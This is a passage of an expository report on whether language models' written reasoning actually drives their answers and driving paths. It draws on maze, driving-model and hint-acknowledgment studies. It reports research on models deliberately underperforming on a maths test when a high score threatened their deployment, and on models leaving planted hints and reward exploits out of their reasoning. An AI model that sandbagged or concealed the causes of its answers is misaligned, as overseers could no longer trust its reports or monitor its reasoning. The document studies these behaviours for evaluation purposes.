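Illegal moves and wrong endpoints were less common in larger models, and a larger share of the remaining errors were paths that ran through obstacles. A route can therefore consist of legal moves from the right start to the right goal and still run through a hazard.

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three prompts on mazes. The first asked only for the path, the second for reasoning and then the path, and the third for the path and then an explanation. The table shows the percentage of 50 mazes (5 × 5 cells) that each model solved when the input listed the connections between cells.

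| Model | Path only | Reasoning, then path | Path, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 86 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 78 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 74 | 80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 30 | 16 |

When the prompt asked only for a path, the most common mistake was to head straight for the goal and ignore the walls, as a driver might take the short road without thinking about the ford. Three of the models did far better when they reasoned first. If a model almost never solves the mazes without writing out its reasoning, its chain of thought is unlikely to describe how it plans when it answers directly.

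The last column is harder to understand. An explanation that comes after the path can't have influenced it, and Wei and colleagues had found no benefit in arithmetic from steps written after the answer. The models may have reasoned before giving the path despite the instruction, or the request may have helped. The model read the questions about which obstacles and dead ends it had avoided, and how it had made sure that the path didn't cross walls, before it wrote the path. If the request did help, a driver who asks for a route and a list of the dangers avoided in the same message may get a different route from a driver who asks only for the route.

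The improvement also depended on how the researchers presented the maze. When they drew the same mazes as grids of characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 34% both with the path-only prompt and when it reasoned first. A path counted only if it matched the reference solution exactly, and some mazes had more than one possible route, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model walked into a wall.

GPT-5-mini may have gained nothing because it is a reasoning model and already thinks before answering. But training a model to reason doesn't guarantee good navigation. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine models on three maps, showing the model only a small window of the map at a time. GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in all 13 attempts on every map, though GPT-5 took 48 steps on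 one map whose shortest route was 25. GPT-5-mini always succeeded on two maps and never on the third. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, succeeded in at most 30% of attempts unless the prompt included examples. The researchers didn't run any model both with and without reasoning, so the study can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Reasoning can also make a capable model slightly worse. In Lin and colleagues' driving tests, reasoning raised the score of a model early in training from 63.7 to 68.9, but lowered that of a more fully trained version from 73.5 to 72.1. With more concise and better organised reasoning, the second model scored 73.9. The driving data belong to the carmaker Li Auto, so outsiders can't easily check these figures.

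### Twenty runs and their reasons

Suppose the experimenter sends the second ford prompt, "reason, then name the road", 20 times, and the model recommends the long road every time. The reasoning cites flooding in 14 runs and the quality of the road surface in four. In the other two, it contains only the irrelevant remark that both roads lead to the clinic.

The model avoided the ford in all 20 runs, so its choice is stable with this prompt. If it took the ford more than about 14% of the time, 20 avoidances in a row would have a probability below 5%. Flooding is the reason it writes most often, but 20 runs give only a rough estimate of how often, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%.

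The counts don't establish that flooding caused 14 of the choices and the road surface caused four, because they fit at least three accounts. The model may have chosen for different reasons in different runs. It may have registered the flooded ford in its activations every time but written about it in only 14 runs. Or one habit, such as picking the road mentioned last, may have produced all 20 answers, while chance determined which reason the model wrote first.

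In the two runs with no relevant reason, the model chose the long road without having written that the ford was dangerous. Even two such runs show that it didn't need to write this to make the choice, though it may still have needed to know it.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as citing a reason. "The surface may be bad after all that rain" could be classified as a reason about road quality or about the effects of the rain, and many chains of thought will give both reasons. Different classification rules could change counts of 14 and four to 11 and seven without any change in the model.

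Because the choice never varies, the experimenter can't test whether it is related to the reason. A harder version of the problem could produce both choices. Suppose the clinic closes in twenty minutes, and the model takes the long road in 12 runs and the ford in eight. If the reasoning describes flooding as a serious risk in 11 of the 12 long-road runs and only two of the eight ford runs, the reason predicts the choice. But both could have a common cause, such as an opening sentence that steers the reasoning toward either danger or time. To find out whether the sentence about flooding affected the choice, the experimenter would have to edit it and let the model continue from there.

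The 14 runs are samples of the reasoning that the model writes when someone asks for it. The model writes no reasoning in a silent run, so the 14 runs don't show that flooding explains 70% of its silent choices.

### Using the reasons to decide what to test

The reasons still help the experimenter decide what to change next. Without the four runs in which the model cited the road surface, the experimenter might not have thought to add that both roads have just been resurfaced. If the model then takes the short road more often, the surface mattered. If its choices don't change, the surface probably didn't matter, at least in these messages.

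Researchers used this approach to investigate why DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did badly on a maths test on purpose. During the task, the model found a document saying that if it scored above 50% on arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of the subject. The obvious explanation was that the model was protecting itself. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score had these consequences, the model scored below 50% in only five of 432 runs, so it was clearly able to do the maths.

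The chains of thought suggested another explanation. The model often seemed unsure what the user wanted. The prompt began by saying that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and the document said that a high score would prevent deployment. From this, the model could infer that the user was asking for a low score.

The two explanations predict different results if the consequences stay the same but the user's wishes become clear. The researchers tested this in two ways, without telling the model to do well in either. In one, they removed the sentence about deployment, marked the passage about consequences as meant for developers, and made the document longer so it looked less like an instruction. In the other, they moved the consequences into a log of past changes, with a note that the rules still applied but the developers had taken them out of the document so the model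 wouldn't see them. Deliberate failure almost disappeared in both versions.

A simpler change worked much less well. The researchers added a sentence saying that the aim was to measure the model's maximum ability, and the model still failed on purpose in 50 of 143 runs (35%), compared with about 6% after the more thorough changes. This was a poor test of whether confusion explained the failures, because the sentence had not changed the model's interpretation as intended. In many of its chains of thought, the model acknowledged the sentence and then argued that the document mattered more. Without that evidence, the results would have counted against the idea that the model was confused.

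The researchers then applied the two successful changes to OpenAI's o3, whose full chain of thought they could not read. Deliberate failure largely disappeared in o3 too, and they concluded that confusion explained nearly all of it in both models.

A researcher who worked on an earlier study of o3 disputed this in the comments. In that study, o3 had failed on purpose when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the score had unrelated consequences. The researcher argued that a model that was merely confused about instructions should have failed in those cases too. The first group replied that the prompt had mentioned deployment, so only consequences involving deployment would contradict it and confuse the model. The researcher then ran prompts that didn't mention deployment, 200 times each, and many of them showed the same pattern. The first group accepted that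 this answered their objection. They had already admitted that their conclusion about o3 was too strong.

The critic and the first group disagreed about how much the two changes had shown. The critic argued that someone can almost always find some combination of edits that stops bad behaviour, and then blame the behaviour on confusion. The first group replied that, rather than searching for a combination that worked, they had designed the edits to remove a specific confusion they had seen in R1's reasoning, and had then applied the same edits to o3. This is a reasonable defence of the R1 result, but it is weaker for o3, because the group did not have o3's full reasoning to show that it was confused in the same way, and the results without any mention of deployment suggest that confusion was not the whole explanation.

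## Testing whether the stated reasoning decided the route

When a model reasons about a flooded ford and then recommends the long road, an experimenter can edit the written reasoning. If the sentence about flooding decided the route, changing it should change the recommendation.

Editing the chain of thought can test causal relevance and causal dependence, but not soundness and completeness, the other two conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful chain of thought. If the stated reasoning affects the route, changing "the ford has probably flooded" to "the ford has probably not flooded" should make the model recommend the long road less often. Editing can't reveal an influence that the text never mentions, such as the order of the roads, so completeness needs other evidence. A reader can judge soundness without an experiment, for example by seeing that "both roads lead to the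 clinic, so take the long one" is a bad argument. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought "causal" if its steps measurably affect the answer, even if it omits other causes. They think such a chain of thought gives a reader partial transparency.

The difference matters most when people use the text to find faults. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the reasoning would look for the wrong fault. Researchers might rely on such text to diagnose errors or to argue that a system is safe to deploy because its reasoning is visible. In a 2025 version of the paper, Barez and colleagues counted 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems (63%) as relying on it. In the later version, they counted 14 of 37 (38%), but they used a five-level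 scale and more manual checks, so the drop probably comes from the method and not from a change in practice.

### Cutting, changing and replacing the text

To edit a chain of thought, the experimenter saves the reasoning the model wrote about the ford, changes it, and puts it back after the original message as if the model had just written it. The model then continues from there to an answer. The experimenter repeats this many times with each version.

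Much of this method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them.

Suppose the model's reasoning about the ford has five sentences, and the experimenter makes it answer after each one. It picks the long road in 60% of runs after the second sentence and in 94% after the third, which states that the ford has probably flooded. The third sentence then seems to have caused the increase. If the model instead picks the long road in 94% of runs before writing anything, it didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer. This is realistic, since Esakkiraja and colleagues could sometimes read a model's decision from its activations before the reasoning began.

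The answer a model would give early in its reasoning can still change, for example if the reasoning goes on to mention a depth gauge in the message that shows only five centimetres of water. Cutting the reasoning short therefore tests whether the model needed the rest of it to reach its answer, but not whether the rest could have changed that answer.

To test whether the stated reasoning decided the route, the experimenter has to insert an error into it. Suppose the model avoids the ford with probability 0.95 when it continues from its own reasoning, and the experimenter changes "the ford has probably flooded" to "the ford is dry". If avoidance falls to 0.40, the text affects the choice. If it falls only to 0.93, the sentence seems to have had little influence. With 100 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the 0.02 difference is about ±0.07, so the result would be hard to reconcile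 with a true drop much larger than 0.09.

The experimenter can also replace all of the stated reasoning, for example with a row of dots of the same length. This tests whether the model needs the words or only the extra computation that comes with more tokens. Wei and colleagues found that dots didn't help with arithmetic. But Barez and colleagues cite later work in which meaningless filler helped models solve problems they had failed, particularly after suitable training.

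### Why an edit can mislead

The experimenter edits the reasoning but not the driver's message, which still mentions heavy rain and a ford. The model may infer again from the message that the ford has probably flooded, and recommend the long road despite the false sentence. A result of 0.93 therefore doesn't prove that the original sentence played no part in the first run.

Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lanham and colleagues' work in which a model still answered 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. A model may reach the same result in several ways at once, so when researchers block one, another can take over. This is sometimes called the Hydra effect.

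If the model's written reasoning mentions both the flooded ford and a bad road surface, deleting either reason may leave the route unchanged because the other is enough. The experimenter would have to delete both to test whether the route depended on them.

Models also ignore errors they wrote themselves. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates that one side of a triangle is 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

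An edit can also make the stated reasoning look more important than it is. A model would rarely write "the ford is dry" just after noting that it rained heavily all night, and such unusual text may disrupt its answer whatever the sentence means. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem to separate this disruption from a real effect of the reasoning.

As a control, the experimenter can put the unedited reasoning back through the same procedure, which should leave the answers unchanged. A second control is to replace the reasoning with a paraphrase. If the paraphrase lowers avoidance from 0.95 to 0.85, and an edit that changes the meaning lowers it to 0.40, only the difference between 0.85 and 0.40 is evidence that the meaning mattered.

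The result will probably also depend on how hard the problem is, because a model's text could matter a great deal on one task and hardly at all on another. A model that can answer the ford question without written reasoning has little need of it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely solved Li and colleagues' mazes unless it wrote out some reasoning, so those steps were probably part of the computation.

### Changing the fact that the model named

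The experimenter can also leave the reasoning alone and run a counterfactual test on the fact that the model named. For any fact f in the message:

effect of f = P(long road | original message) − P(long road | message with f changed)

Suppose the experimenter adds that a gauge at the ford shows five centimetres of water, and the model reasons again from the new message. If avoidance falls from 0.95 to 0.25, the drop of 0.70 supports the model's account. If it falls only to 0.90, the account was probably wrong. The experimenter should also change details the model did not mention. If swapping the order of the roads also lowers avoidance, by 0.35, the account was right about the ford but left out another cause.

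This test uses ordinary messages, so it avoids the problem of unnatural reasoning text. But it works equally well on an explanation written after the choice, so it can't establish that the written reasoning affected the route. The model may have responded directly to the rain and merely reported this correctly.

The experimenter can separate the two influences by pairing the reasoning about one message with the other message. These invented figures are the probabilities of avoiding the ford.

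| | Reasoning describes a flooded ford | Reasoning describes a dry ford |
|---|---|---|
| Message describes heavy rain | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Message describes a dry week | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Changing both the message and the reasoning lowers avoidance by 0.80. Changing only the reasoning lowers it by 0.55, and changing only the message lowers it by 0.10. The model's written reasoning therefore has much more influence than the message. These individual effects add up to 0.65. The remaining 0.15 appears only when both change, because either the message or the reasoning alone is sometimes enough to keep the model away from the ford.

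A model that ignored its reasoning might instead have rates of 0.95 and 0.93 in the top row and 0.17 and 0.15 in the bottom row. Both models would pass the test of the named fact, because both avoid the ford 95% of the time after rain and 15% of the time after a dry week.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set a stricter standard for driving models. If someone overwrites the written decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the vehicle should turn right, and the model should not be able to recover the original path directly from the camera images. Under this standard, the two rows of the table in the ford example would be identical.

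That is a clear definition of reasoning that fully determines an action, but such reasoning isn't obviously desirable. If a model mistakenly writes that the ford is dry, the driver is safer if the model can still take account of the rain mentioned in the message.

### How the text can reach a vehicle's path

Driving models provide the most direct tests of these ideas, because they choose paths around real hazards. Whether a vision-language-action model's reasoning can affect its path depends on how the developers connected the two.

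In AutoVLA, the same language model writes the reasoning and then the path, as one sequence of tokens. This is the closest match to a chatbot that reasons about the ford and then names a road. In Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, a language model writes a sentence giving the decision and its cause, and a separate component computes the path from the language model's activations, including those for the images and the sentence. ORION's language model answers several rounds of questions about the scene, but its path planner receives only a compressed summary, not the written answers.

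Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models. They left out a fifth, OmniDrive, because its path planner receives nothing from the written reasoning, so editing the text could not change the path. OmniDrive's text could still describe the scene accurately without helping to cause the path.

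### Five edits to a driving model's reasoning

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning that each model had written about a scene, then had the model compute a new path from the same images. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, substituted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, or negated the decision with a fixed template. For example, "nudge left" around a truck on the right became "nudge right" around a truck on the left.

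They also made a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

effect of edit = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance in metres between corresponding points on two paths. The table shows the average effects on 349 real driving events and how much each model's path changed when the researchers blanked its camera images.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
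|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Decision negated | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Camera images blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path changed most when the text was missing or meaningless, and less when the text gave a different decision. The model seems to need some text in that position, but its path depends only weakly on what the text means. Manalu and colleagues found the same pattern for AutoVLA on a second set of 799 scenes. ORION behaved similarly on that set, where filler moved its path by 0.194 metres and changing the decision moved it no more than a paraphrase did.

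With Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting its sentence of reasoning changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but all three edits that changed the meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. The model could evidently compute much the same path without the sentence, yet a false sentence still affected the path. An experimenter who only deleted the sentence would have wrongly concluded that it had no influence.

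Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and path as weak, partly because even the largest effect was only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a driving model should depend heavily on its cameras. Rewriting the decision moved the last point of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average, which could matter a lot in traffic. However, these distances measure only how far the path moved, not whether the vehicle followed the edited text.

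### Text that matches the path without causing it

A simpler check is to compare the model's text with its path. Manalu and colleagues did this for scenes in which the unedited reasoning included a move to the left or right. On the larger set, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance. A bend in the road could hide a small sideways movement, so some of these mismatches may not be real. But for Alpamayo-1.5, the typical endpoints after "left" and "right" were only 0.01 metres apart.

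AutoVLA's path depended little on the content of its reasoning, yet someone using this check would trust its reasoning more than any other model's. The images and navigation instructions probably influence both its text and its path, so the two agree without one causing the other.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer case in ORION, which they tested in CARLA, the driving simulator that had also produced its training data. ORION's written intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed was consistent with its movement in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard.

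The researchers then replaced ORION's reasoning on an empty road. They wrote several texts to make it brake and one to make it accelerate, but only the acceleration text made it brake more than usual. Next they took reasoning that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of another run. This shortened the predicted distance over the next three seconds in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.437 metres.

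ORION's reasoning affects its path, but not through its meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words into a random order, the effect was almost identical, at 81.4% of steps and 0.429 metres. When they replaced the reasoning with the word "depicts" repeated, the effect nearly doubled to 0.846 metres. The general description of the scene also often had more influence than the driving instruction, which most readers would expect to matter more. An edit therefore needs one control that keeps the words but destroys their meaning, and another that keeps the meaning but changes the words.

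### A model whose reasoning did steer it

Nguyen and colleagues got a very different result with Alpamayo-1.5. In a scene with an empty road and a green light, they replaced the model's reasoning with text about a pedestrian, a car in the way, or a clear road on which to accelerate. The figures show how this changed the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds.

| Inserted text | First route | Second route |
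|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 0.000 m | 0.000 m |
| Pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.334 m |
| Car | −0.391 m | −0.328 m |
| Accelerate | +0.083 m | +0.233 m |

The first row is a control, which shows that inserting text doesn't by itself disturb the path. The other changes are all in the direction the inserted text describes, and they accumulate. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with its own reasoning, because it was braking for a car that existed only in the text. The acceleration text had no clear effect over the same period.

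On the second route, Alpamayo-1.5 did not finish in any of its four attempts. It kept getting stuck because its own reasoning described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with the acceleration text, it finished every time. Someone who read the original reasoning would have correctly identified why the vehicle stopped, even though the reasoning was false.

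These effects may be larger than they would be on real roads. Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real driving footage, not CARLA's images, so it may have relied on the text more than usual because it had trouble interpreting the scene. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits. They also put obstacles on the simulated road while telling the model that the road was clear, and concluded that the text had less influence when the obstacle was easier to see.

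The older Alpamayo-R1 showed effects three to five times weaker. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to additional training that rewarded Alpamayo-1.5 for agreement between its reasoning and its actions. That is plausible, but they also report that the newer model has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### A conflicting result on the same model

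Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no influence of the stated reasoning on Alpamayo-1.5's path. In one scene, where a car accelerates straight through a green light, they replaced the model's reasoning with five contradictory versions, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five paths were nearly the same, even when the researchers hid the camera images, the record of the car's recent movement, or both.

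The researchers ran the same test on a second driving model, OpenREAD, and two general-purpose models. The inserted reasoning had no effect on any of them when the images were available. With the images hidden, it changed OpenREAD's paths, and changed them more when the model also lacked the record of its movement. The two general-purpose models produced meaningless paths without images, so little can be learned from them about the role of the text.

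The result for OpenREAD fits Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that text matters more when the model has less visual input. The result for Alpamayo-1.5 is harder to reconcile with their conclusion or with Manalu and colleagues'. An effect of the text might not show in a single clear scene, but the text should have had more influence once the model had neither images nor a record of movement, and it still made no difference. The text may have no influence in this scene, but the result would be the same if the inserted text never reached the component that computes the path.

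The evidence that the text can affect Alpamayo-1.5 is stronger. Manalu and colleagues tested hundreds of scenes, and Nguyen and colleagues found braking and acceleration in the expected directions on two routes. Chembu and colleagues limit their claim to four models in one scene and report results in categories such as "no effect" and "some effect", not in metres.

Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly ever reflected whether its reasoning described a move to the left or the right, but text about obstacles clearly changed its speed. Its reasoning may influence its speed more than its steering. Manalu and colleagues' combined distances can't confirm this because they don't separate movement along the road from movement across it.

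Reasoning that influences the path is also of limited value if it is poor. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models what was affecting the car in each scene and what would change if, for example, a light turned red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing and 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model that they treat as its parent. Answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement between reasoning and action restricted the kinds of reasoning Alpamayo-1.5 produces. However, they base this on three models with different training and did not retrain any of them to check.

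### Changing the road instead of the reasoning

Testing the named fact in a driving model means changing what the cameras show. Manalu and colleagues found scenes in which a model's reasoning cited a particular object, such as a stopped truck, and removed the object from the images, along with traces such as shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes that still showed signs of the object, which left 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. Each model then wrote new reasoning and computed a new path.

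The new reasoning never treated the missing object as present, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions depended on the images. But the paths did not always match the new descriptions. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 originally wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

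Chembu and colleagues asked each model what path the car would take if something in the scene were different, but left the images unchanged. ORION gave practically the same path as for the original scene in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive in 89.0% and SimLingo in 80.4%. WiseAD made a suitable change in 48.7% of cases, more than twice as often as the next-best driving model.

Those results are weak evidence that a model's normal reasoning has no effect. A vehicle should not necessarily follow a sentence about a red light when its cameras show a green one. The ford example has no such conflict, because the driver's message is the model's only source of information about the roads.

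Foutter and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to images of 66 German driving scenes. They then used Gemini to judge whether each planner's reasoning and path were each appropriate to the hazard. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the reasoning was appropriate and the percentage in which the path was. The last column counts only scenes in which both were appropriate and the hazard was correctly identified as the cause.

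| Planner | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both, for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistent reasoning | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Trained only to reduce path errors | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

Foutter and colleagues emphasise that the first planner did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo-1.5 in the last column, but with so few scenes, that is about five scenes to three. If the first planner's reasoning and path had responded independently of each other, their responses would have coincided in about four scenes by chance, so five is little evidence of a link between them.

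The first two columns show more about unexplained avoidance. The first planner chose an appropriate path in response to the hazard in 21 scenes but gave appropriate reasoning about it in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, it chose an appropriate path without appropriate reasoning. This shows that a model can avoid a danger without explaining why, even when it writes its reasoning first.

Some planners also described a response that they did not carry out. When the researchers painted a cyclist into the road, the planner trained only to reduce path errors wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, but steered without braking. The low scores overall may be partly because none of the planners had been trained on such artificial images.

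### Training the text and the path to agree

A model can learn to drive better without reasoning better. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after training that rewarded good paths, using 200 scenes. After the training, it often planned a more accurate path even when a human annotator judged its reasoning to be no better, or even worse.

They tried to improve both together with Pinocchio, a model they trained to spot inconsistencies. It checks whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the stated decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. They rewarded a planner for passing these checks as well as for accurate paths.

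On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of this planner's responses passed every check, compared with 43.4% for the planner trained only to reduce path errors. This planner's average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. Gemini supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and also judged the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce responses that Gemini would pass. Human annotators agreed with Gemini on most of a sample of 100 responses, though less reliably on whether the justification followed from the description.

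A planner that computed its path entirely through its reasoning would pass all of these checks, but Foutter and colleagues point out that a planner could also pass them while computing its path in some other way. They did not edit the trained planner's reasoning to see whether its path changed, so the training may have taught it to write reasoning that matches its path without making the path depend on that reasoning.

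## Causes that the stated reasoning leaves out

Suppose the driver's message also includes a note that the clinic's dispatcher prefers the long road. Without the note, the model reasons and then recommends the long road in 60 of 100 runs. With the note, it does so in 95, and its reasoning mentions only that the ford has probably flooded. (These figures are invented.)

Everything in that reasoning may be true. The ford probably has flooded, and this may have contributed to all 95 recommendations. But the model would not have made about 35 of them without the note, and a driver who reads the reasoning can't tell that the note had any effect. The reasoning therefore fails Barez and colleagues' completeness condition.

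The omission matters because it will lead the driver to make wrong predictions. After reading several paragraphs about flooding, the driver will expect the model to avoid the ford whatever the dispatcher wants. But if the dispatcher favours the short road in the next note, the model might send the driver through the ford and write only that this way is quicker.

Editing the sentence about flooding or changing the rain would not reveal the note's effect. Researchers have to suspect a cause that the stated reasoning leaves out before they can test it, so they usually plant one themselves and check whether the model mentions it.

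### How the hint experiment works

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as one suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning rarely mentioned the features. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

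Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the approach to reasoning models. The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these cases include reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

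*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports Chen and colleagues' finding that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

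The third step discards most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and many failed to mention the hint in those cases too. This omission is different, because a hint that the model ignored did not cause its answer.

In the ford example, a note that favours the long road can't change the model's choice in any run where it would have taken the long road anyway. The experimenter should therefore also test a note that favours the ford.

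### Allowing for random switches

A model can give different answers to the same question, so some switches have nothing to do with the hint. In those cases the model has no reason to mention the hint, but the experiment still counts this as an omission.

Suppose the experimenter gives the model 200 route problems with four roads each, then repeats each problem with a note favouring one of the three roads the model did not choose. The model switches to the favoured road in 80 problems, switches to one of the other two roads in 20, and keeps its first choice in 100. Its reasoning mentions the note in 28 of the 80 switches to the favoured road, so the uncorrected rate of mentioning the note is 28 / 80, or 35%.

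Nobody recommended the roads in the 20 other switches, so those were presumably random. If random switches are equally likely to land on any road, each of the two roads received about 10 of them, and the favoured road probably received another 10. The note then accounts for about 70 of the 80 switches, and the corrected rate is 28 / 70, or 40%. In general:

corrected rate = M / (S − R / (n − 2))

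S is the number of switches to the hinted option, M is the number of those switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint, R is the number of switches to other options, and n is the number of options. The formula assumes that the model doesn't mention the hint when it switches at random.

The original ford problem has only two roads, so n − 2 is zero and the formula fails. Every switch goes to the favoured road, so the experimenter cannot use switches to a third road to estimate how often the model switches at random. The experimenter could instead send the message repeatedly without the note and count how often the answer changes.

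METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its August 2025 report *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that Chen and colleagues' correction also assumed that a model guesses evenly among the options, when it may have already ruled some out. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, and it got 16 of those right the second time.

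The same thing could happen with the roads. If the model has ruled out two of the four, nearly all its random switches will be between the other two. R will be close to zero, so the formula will attribute almost all the switches to the note and make the model's reasoning look less complete than it is.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the experiment with twelve open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions from a general exam (MMLU) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). He gave each model every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint only rearranged the options, while the other five were written text and produced 10,276 switches.

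Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged the cases where the program found none. The table shows the percentage of switches that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
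|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five hints | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Size explained very little of the difference. Newer models did better than older ones in the DeepSeek and Qwen families, but that is only two comparisons.

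The dispatcher's note is most like the professor's opinion, since both express the preference of someone with apparent authority. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models failed to acknowledge the professor's influence in almost half the cases. Young suggests that models acknowledge social pressure less readily than rule-breaking, which their training may have encouraged them to point out.

However, the professor was always wrong, while the dispatcher's preference for the long road is sensible. When other researchers repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment on thirty models in 2026, every model acknowledged hints to the correct answer less often than hints to a wrong one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. There are usually good reasons for a correct answer, such as the flooded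 ford, and a model can write about those instead of the hint. Young's rates may therefore overstate how often a model would acknowledge the dispatcher's note.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. He suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge may have applied a broader standard.

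The measured rate of acknowledgment can depend heavily on which model judges the reasoning. In a study of thirty models, two judges evaluated the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning. Claude 3 Opus produced a rate close to Chen and colleagues' figure, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 found considerably more acknowledgment. Without independently verified labels, the researchers could not tell which judge was right.

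*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used the 10,276 answer switches from *Lie to Me* to compare two methods of judging whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint. One method combined a phrase search with a panel, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4. They disagreed most about the professor hint. In 883 cases, the phrase search and panel counted the reasoning as acknowledging the hint and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened in two. Young attributes this to the phrase search detecting any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was used to judge whether the answer depended on it.

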